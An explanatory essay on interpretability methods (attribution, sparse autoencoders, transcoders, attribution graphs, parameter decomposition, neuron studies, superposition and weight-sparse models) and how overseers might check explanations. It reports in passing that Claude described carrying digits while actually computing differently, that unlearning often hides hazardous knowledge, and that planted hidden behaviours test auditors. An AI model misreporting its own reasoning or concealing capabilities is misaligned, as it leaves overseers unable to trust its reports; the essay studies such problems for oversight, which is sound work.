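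LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a short linear model to the results, counting the copies most like hers more heavily. The weights in the linear model are the explanation. If the applicant is far below the income limit and far above the debt limit, the original model also refuses all the close copies, so LIME may give both income and debt a weight of zero. SHAP would still attribute part of the refusal to each. Both programs are working correctly, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to her data and SHAP compares her with a reference.

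### Disagreement and an impossibility theorem

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied how often attribution methods conflict. They interviewed data scientists, who said that two explanations disagree if they pick out different top inputs, rank them differently or give them opposite signs. The researchers scored disagreement by these criteria and compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on news articles, photographs, and records of defendants and borrowers. The methods often disagreed. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, many used rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

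Agreement wouldn't have settled the matter either. Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved an impossibility theorem, published in 2024, that rests on three assumptions:

- The attributions add up exactly to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction for the reference group.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class, such as neural networks, and the user knows nothing else about it.

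SHAP meets the first two conditions. When all three hold, using attributions to judge whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output is, in the worst case, no better than guessing at random.

Suppose two lenders each use a model that predicts default from card balances alone, and the average predicted risk is 20% at both.

| Card balance | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
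|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 28% | 32% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $5,500 | 32% | 28% |

SHAP attributes 10 percentage points of extra risk to a borrower's $5,000 balance in both models. Paying off $500 would lower her risk in model A and raise it in model B, and she can't tell from the attribution which model she faces.

The theorem describes the worst case, which lenders can often rule out. For example, a lender that forces predicted risk to rise with debt has ruled out model B. The theorem also doesn't contradict FinRegLab's finding that some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, because identifying those inputs is different from predicting what a small change would do. Bilodeau and his colleagues recommend defining the question, then answering it by running the model repeatedly. A lender that wants to know whether $500 less debt would reverse a decision can rerun the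 model with the lower figure.

A model's owner can also make attributions misleading on purpose, so a regulator needs enough access to run its own checks.

### Splitting activations into features

In a language model, an attribution can show that a word mattered without showing what the model did with it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to fill that gap. Training and using one takes five steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activation at one layer, a list of numbers, for each piece of text.
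2. An encoder gives every feature in a long dictionary a strength, and sets all but a few of the strengths to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt activation.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.
5. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it.

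A hypothetical layer with only two numbers can hold three features if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The simplest encoder measures how far an activation points in each direction and discards negative results. For the activation (2, 0), it gives 2 for A and −1 for B and C, so it keeps only A, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If A and B are both present with a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), but the encoder gives only 0.5 for each, so the rebuilt activation is half the size it should be. Real autoencoders learn better encoders, but they still leave an error when features overlap.

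Researchers test a feature by changing its strength while the model runs. In May 2024 Anthropic published dictionaries of up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and others responded to insecure code, flattery and deception. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model started to write that it was the bridge. This was good evidence that recognisable concepts in the model affect what it writes, though pushing a feature far beyond its normal range doesn't show how much it matters in ordinary use.

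### Tracing a computation

An autoencoder describes one point in a model, so it can't by itself explain how the model gets from one point to the next. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing an autoencoder feature through the MLP is impractical because the feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

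A transcoder replaces an MLP block. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time, but it is trained to predict the block's output from the block's input. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the output, scaled by the feature's strength, so researchers can calculate what it contributes to features in later layers.

Anthropic's researchers used this to draw attribution graphs, which they introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. For a single prompt, they replace the MLPs with transcoders, hold the attention pattern fixed and add the transcoders' errors back as separate terms. They draw an arrow for each contribution from one feature to another, then remove the weak ones. To check the graph, they suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

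They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, another production model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graphs also showed that one of the model's own explanations was unfaithful. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

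The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Because the researchers held attention fixed, the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes the most important step.

### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders are separate networks that imitate parts of the model. Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a version called VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

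W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the incoming activation points along its direction v and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions.

Many sets of components add up to the same matrix, so training has to select a useful one. A helper network estimates which components the model needs for each piece of text, and training keeps the number of needed components small. The model's predictions must also stay nearly the same when the other components are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination.

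That last requirement prevents a mistake that simpler tests allow. Suppose one component pushes the model towards "he" by 5 points and another pushes it away by 5. Removing either one alone shifts the prediction by 5 points, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes them together would label both unimportant. There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD searches for the ones that do the most damage and trains against those. In their Alignment Forum summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this search seemed important for finding the parts that matter, which casts some doubt on circuits that others found without it.

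Bushnaq and his co-workers tried VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. The model used about 10,000 components in all and an average of 205 for each piece of text. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of "to be". VPD also handled attention, which transcoders leave out. Removing one component sharply reduced the model's attention to recent words, while removing most of the others had little effect. The team then edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicted words for emotions, and the predictions changed as expected.

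The decomposition is still only partly robust. The researchers searched for damaging combinations and measured how far these could push its predictions from the original model's, where zero means no difference. The difference was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but nobody has settled how much robustness is enough.

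### What the decompositions leave out

Researchers often report a decomposition's error on a scale that can make it look more complete than it is. On this scale, 0% means deleting a layer's activations and 100% means leaving the model untouched. The VPD version of the small model, using only the components identified as important, each at its estimated strength, had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.99, compared with 2.71 for the original. If deleting the activations had raised the loss to 10, VPD would have scored 96%. But the original model had reached that 2.99 loss after 9% of its training. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) made the same criticism of how autoencoder errors are reported, and warned that tracing a circuit could degrade a model further because it requires several autoencoders at once.

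An overseer can't assume that whatever the decomposition misses is unimportant, because it may be exactly what the model learned late in training, including rare skills and subtle behaviour.

The features also vary with the training run. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features when the runs differed only in their random starting point. A larger dictionary also tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so a feature for all legal text might become separate features for contracts and court rulings. VPD was less sensitive to dictionary size. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 components even when the researchers raised the number available eightfold, while the transcoders used nearly every feature they were given.

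Some standard scores for explanations are nearly as good when the model being explained has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. Another language model labelled a sample of the autoencoders' features, then tried to recognise the text that activated them from the labels. In many settings, the labelling model succeeded about as often for the random copies as for the trained models.

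The likely reason is that text already has structure. A random network still responds to the word "Tuesday" in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature and label it accurately. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should, but in random copies they still responded to only one or a few. The trained models' features may therefore be real, but a high labelling score isn't evidence that they are.

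Other methods have the same weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) say in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attributions, autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-imaging software appeared to find signs of social perception in a dead salmon.

Researchers who know what they are looking for can also use a probe, which is less expensive than an autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that probes detected harmful intent better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, especially on kinds of text missing from the training examples. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.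 However, researchers can't use a probe to find a concept that nobody has labelled, and a probe may detect information that the model never uses. Autoencoders are therefore more useful for exploring a model than for monitoring it for a known danger.

### The return to neurons

All these methods build new units because researchers thought a network's own neurons were unreadable. In an influential 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Several groups have since argued that the neurons were more readable than they seemed.

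Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons measured the wrong thing, because circuit studies had used an MLP's output as a stand-in for its neurons. Each neuron produces a number, and a final matrix mixes these numbers into the output. Using the numbers before mixing made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for how the model matched verbs to subjects, much as in circuits made of autoencoder features.

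They also repeated the Dallas question on Llama. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups Anthropic had found in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata gave the most optimistic estimate. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses as separate sets and judged that about 90% of these sets had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job grows. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. He calls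 the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak responses are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

His colleagues tested neuron descriptions more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion pieces of text.

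The November 2026 work from Anthropic's fellowship programme addressed two further objections to studying neurons. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret what each neuron adds. This technique, which Anthropic had described that July in the Transformer Circuits Thread, connects internal directions with words. They found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

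These findings weaken the argument that developers must redesign language models to get readable units. If most neurons already have one main function, people can study them directly and avoid the error an autoencoder adds. A new design would then need another advantage, such as fewer active parts or simpler connections between them.

Even when individual neurons are readable, a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many for a person to interpret easily, as Arora and colleagues accept. By inneratom-ai's measurements, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The 200 neurons for verb agreement explain only the choice between two forms of a verb. Arora and colleagues propose grouping the neurons and improving the automatic descriptions.

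The neurons are also only part of the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doesn't expect overlapping directions among MLP neurons, partly because VPD found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. She does expect them in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information, because far more has to fit there. If she is right, a person might be able to interpret most neurons but still struggle to follow the information passed between them.

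Nearly all this evidence comes from models that anyone can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though at least some of the techniques probably do.

### What an explanation should pass before an overseer relies on it

The first way to check an explanation is to change the part of the model it describes. If that part represents Texas and affects the answer, changing it should change the answer in the expected way. When Arora and his co-workers tested their six groups of neurons on the Dallas question, changing any of five groups changed the model's top answer, but changing the group labelled "state" did not. That label may still be right, but the test gives an overseer no reason to rely on it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*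 adds that the model should use the same representation in different contexts. The equivalent check for a feature attribution is to change the input and rerun the model.

A part can have a real effect and still be a small part of the story, so the explanation also has to be complete. Arora and his co-workers measure this in two ways. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer. Then

share kept = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

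share left = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that the researchers set every part to its average value, which removes the information about this prompt. A perfect circuit has a share kept of 1 and a share left of 0. Suppose the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 points, and by 0 points with nothing. With only the circuit, the preference is 3.6 points, so the share kept is 0.9, which is nearly perfect. But if the preference is still 2 points without the circuit, the share left is 0.5, and the model has another route to the same answer. If an overseer disabled this circuit to stop a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour would survive. Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to circuits in models trained so that most of their weights are zero.

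Stability is easier to check, because doing so mainly requires repeating the analysis. The main reasons for a refused loan should survive a reasonable change of reference group, and a feature that supports a safety claim should reappear when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against specific alternatives. A random network is an obvious alternative to include, because if the method explains it just as well, its success on the real model is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

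The hardest test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, then claim success because the model scores badly on questions about that knowledge. Their claim implies that the knowledge won't come back under other conditions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined several of these methods for cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although the low scores had suggested that the training worked. Studying the models' neurons helped them show how the knowledge was hidden.

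Researchers can also plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. This gives them a known answer to check the auditor's findings against, which Nanda says interpretability usually lacks. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped auditors find such behaviours. But a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before the further training, which an outside overseer may not have.

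## Why large models use superposition and what removing it would cost

Ordinary training appears to produce superposition, in which a language model represents features in overlapping directions. If each feature had its own dimension, researchers wouldn't need autoencoders to separate them. How much developers would lose by removing superposition depends on how much capacity it saves.

### How a million directions fit into 4,096 dimensions

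A language model's activation at each layer is a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, so a model with a width of 4,096 can represent at most 4,096 features that don't affect each other.

Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. A random direction has m coordinates of about 1/√m each, so the overlap of two such directions is a sum of m products of about 1/m each, with random signs. Most of these cancel, which leaves

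typical overlap ≈ √m × 1/m = 1/√m

For m = 4,096, this is about 0.016 (1/64), or an angle of roughly 89 degrees. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and fewer than 100 of those pairs would overlap by more than 0.1.

The overlaps add noise. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation points in that feature's direction, and every other active feature shifts the reading slightly up or down. With k features active in m dimensions, the noise is about √(k/m), as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ball and the Box*. Suppose a model stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions, active features have a strength of 1, and the next layer treats any reading above 0.5 as active.

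| Features active at once | Typical noise | Inactive features misread as active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | None |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | About 156,000 |

Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Language seems to suit it, since most words have nothing to do with any given person, place or topic.

Li and colleagues studied how wide a layer must be for a network to check every pair of features and report which pairs are active together. When only a tiny fraction of the features are active, the required width grows roughly as the number of active features times the logarithm of the number stored. Doubling the number of active features doubles the width, as does going from a million stored features to a trillion. They also found that errors cluster, so a network can be right about every pair on almost all inputs and still make many mistakes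 at once on a rare one.

### What the toy model showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of varying importance with only two numbers. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

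The ReLU lets a model store two features in opposite directions. If only feature A is present, its opposite, B, gets a reading of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If both are present, they cancel out and the method fails. This happens on 4% of inputs if each feature appears independently 20% of the time, but on only 0.01% if each appears 1% of the time. In the pentagon, a feature also gives each of its neighbours a false reading of about 0.31. A negative offset can remove this but also weakens the true readings.

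Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for the loss of a similar network without the ReLU:

loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second, taken over pairs of different features, is the loss from overlap. Without the ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss when only one feature is active, so storing extra features can lower the total loss if they are rare.

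The researchers also tested whether networks could compute with overlapping features. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were rare enough, the network handled more than 20 by using each neuron for several features, which introduced some error.

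Features in the toy networks tended to switch abruptly between having their own dimension, sharing one and being left out. Elhage and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that every model might have some setting in which superposition disappears. Penalising activity in the hidden layer removed superposition from their own networks but increased the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the toy model's map of these regimes is conceptual and isn't a proof about every layer of a real network.

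As superposition formed in these experiments, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. Because features overlap, an attacker can disturb an important one by slightly changing many unrelated ones.

### Giving every feature its own dimension

A model with a million features and no overlap would need a width of a million, about 244 times a width of 4,096. A dense square weight matrix, which connects every dimension in one layer to every dimension in the next, would have about 60,000 times as many entries. Even a million features may be far too few, since Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features.

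Most of those entries would probably be zero, because a feature for Harry Potter has no reason to affect most of the others. The cost then depends on how many connections each feature needs:

| Design | Width | Nonzero weights per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features, dense weights | 4,096 | 17 million |
| Separate features, dense weights | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |
| Separate features, 1,000 connections each | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
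| Separate features, 17 connections each | 1,000,000 | 17 million |

Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would reduce performance if the number of neurons were fixed, but they pointed out that the real constraint is computing power. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text, so neurons that deal with German needn't run on French. If a model used computing power only for active neurons, a developer could split a mixed neuron into several dedicated ones without using much more computing power. They thought superposition would probably not be the best design under those conditions, though they considered the conditions too optimistic.

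### How much a network can compute in superposition

Theoretical work gives a better idea of what superposition saves. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of checking which pairs of yes-or-no features are active together. A network with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random group of features and makes it respond when at least two of them are active. To check a pair, the network averages all the neurons whose groups contain both features. Other active features may activate some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are active. The number of neurons needed then grows more slowly than the number of features, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

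Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that reduce them. With these, a network of width d can simulate a yes-or-no circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, that is about 262,000, or 64 times the network's width.

A layer of n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, the layer can compute at most about n²/log n of them. The proof is essentially a counting argument. A network needs a different setting of its weights for each set of outputs it might have to compute, and n² weights with a few bits each allow a limited number of settings. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the formula gives one to two million features, though it omits a constant factor. Adler and Shavit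 also designed a network that comes close to the limit.

Adler and Shavit's minimum for the total size of the weights applies with or without superposition. In the pair-checking task, a network with a separate neuron for each output needs only two incoming weights per neuron, plus a record of which two features those weights come from. The total size of these weights and records grows at the same rate as the minimum. For this task, superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons but hardly reduces the information the weights must hold.

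A sparse network could in principle run on about as much compute as a dense one, but current chips handle dense matrices much more efficiently than scattered weights, and training has to find the right connections. Only experiments with actual designs can show how much extra compute this takes.

The theory also relies on strong assumptions. Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. Real features may also vary in degree instead of being simply on or off. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are rare.

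### Superposition and the gains from larger models

As language models get larger, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition helps explain this. They adapted the 2022 toy model and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero. With strong decay, the model represented only the most common features, but when they weakened or reversed the decay, it represented nearly all the features, with overlap between them.

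Without superposition, a model of width m represents roughly the m most common features, and its loss comes from the features it leaves out. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss comes from squared overlaps between feature vectors. A typical overlap is 1/√m, so the loss scales as 1/m and halves when the width doubles. This scaling held for many frequency patterns, but not when a few features were much more common than the others.

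The difference could be large for language, because Liu, Liu and Gore found that α is close to 1 for the words and word fragments that language models process. If α is 1.1, doubling the width of the toy model reduces the loss by about 50% with superposition but only 7% without it.

They then examined four families of open language models: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They treated each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a feature and measured how much the features overlapped in the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m. Across the four families, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as about 1/m^0.91, close to the toy model's prediction of 1/m. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, implied an exponent of 0.88.

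The match in exponents is suggestive, but the overlaps are weak evidence because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and an output layer has to fit a vocabulary much larger than the model's width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements don't identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Larger models also usually have more layers, and Liu, Liu and Gore did not study the errors that arise as those layers process text. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the toy model has a single bottleneck, unlike a language model with many layers.

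Superposition may therefore be part of why larger models reliably improve. If so, a developer who removed it without widening the model could expect substantially worse performance. But a sparse model could be much wider with the same amount of computation, and nobody has shown that every such model must improve more slowly with size. Liu, Liu and Gore instead suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, though they acknowledge that this may make the models harder to interpret.

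### Overlapping features, mixed neurons and unreadable computations

Discussions of superposition often confuse three claims: that features overlap, that single neurons mix concepts, and that nobody can read the whole computation. Chan (2024) separates the first two in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. Suppose feature A raises the activity of two neurons equally, while feature B raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. Neurons can also appear mixed because a feature doesn't correspond to a direction, or because the network doesn't use separate features at all. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis in their recent survey.

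*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some mixed neurons. This applies to each part of a model separately, so the evidence from Arora and colleagues and others that neurons are more readable than expected doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the same model, such as in the channel between layers. Similarly, overlaps in the output layer don't show that neurons are mixed.

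Even if researchers could identify every feature, overlap would still make the whole computation hard to understand. A weight that responds to one feature also responds slightly to every feature that overlaps with it. Two layers with a million features each have a trillion possible connections between them, and nearly all would have some small strength, whether or not they did anything useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections a central obstacle to understanding a model in general. They developed attribution graphs, which trace one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid these connections.

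Removing superposition would remove the accidental connections but leave the useful ones. If each feature also had its own neuron, researchers could list all the features by listing the neurons. But if each of a million features had 1,000 useful connections, a person would still have a billion to examine between one layer and the next.

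## Language models built to be interpretable: designs and results

### Making neurons compete

In 2022 Anthropic's researchers tried to train language models whose neurons would be readable from the start. They changed the step that turns a neuron's input into its output, using what they called a softmax linear unit:

output = x × softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron in a layer a share based on the strength of its input. The shares add up to 1, and a single strong input gets nearly all of the total. A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. During training, this pushes the network toward putting each feature in its own neuron.

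Models with the new unit predicted text less well until the researchers added layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's average output and rescales the outputs to a standard size. But this step also allowed mixed signals through again, as a hypothetical layer of four neurons shows.

| | Inputs | After the softmax linear unit | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in one neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
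| Feature spread over two neurons | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The competition makes the spread-out signal about a tenth as strong as the concentrated one, but normalisation then gives the two rows the same overall size. In blinded tests, the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The researchers suspected that the unit made some features easier to read and hid others.

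Anthropic later took this competition to its limit by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These networks had no superposition, but their neurons still mixed concepts. Bricken and colleagues explain the mixing with an example network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word.

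- If the neuron responds only to A, the network is certain when A occurs and otherwise guesses among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to A and B, the network always guesses between two words. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training favours neurons that mix several meanings because they give a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning.

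Their example has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, the network could give each feature its own neuron and bring the loss to zero. A much wider network might therefore avoid mixing, but nearly all of its weights would have to be zero to avoid an enormous number of nonzero weights.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models of that kind on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

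Under these limits, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the network. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so the limits favor keeping it in one place. The researchers could also widen a model without adding connections.

The models were tested on 20 simple coding tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

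To find the part of a model that performs a task, the team used a pruning program. It puts a switch on every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the shared channel between layers. A node that is switched off stays at its average value. The program then adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ is the price of a node, much like the price of a rule in CORELS. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. Measured by their connections, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

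The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

1. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
3. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

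Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because doubling the number of words around the same brackets halves the average. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the circuit had not been fitted to reproduce the error.

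The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and studied them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Even the bracket circuit was hard to isolate. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

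### What sparse weights cost

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one could cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Much of this inefficiency comes from the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, which can skip scattered zeros. Gao and his co-workers think better software would help, but they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would be less efficient than one designed for dense models, because it would need extra wiring to fetch each weight separately. They think their models will probably never be as capable as frontier models.

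Widening the models improved both their predictions and their circuits, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to reduce the computation that sparse models require: finding more efficient training methods, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. As a first step toward extraction, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the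 dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

With bridges, a developer could keep an efficient dense model and build a sparse counterpart only for a narrow concern such as deception. But the sparse model would then be a post hoc explanation of the dense one, and an overseer would have to check its faithfulness, as with any other post hoc explanation.

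### Whether the small circuits are real

In 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

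The program can do this because it has so many nodes to choose from. It can produce almost any output by switching off the right combination, and the remaining nodes look like a mechanism.

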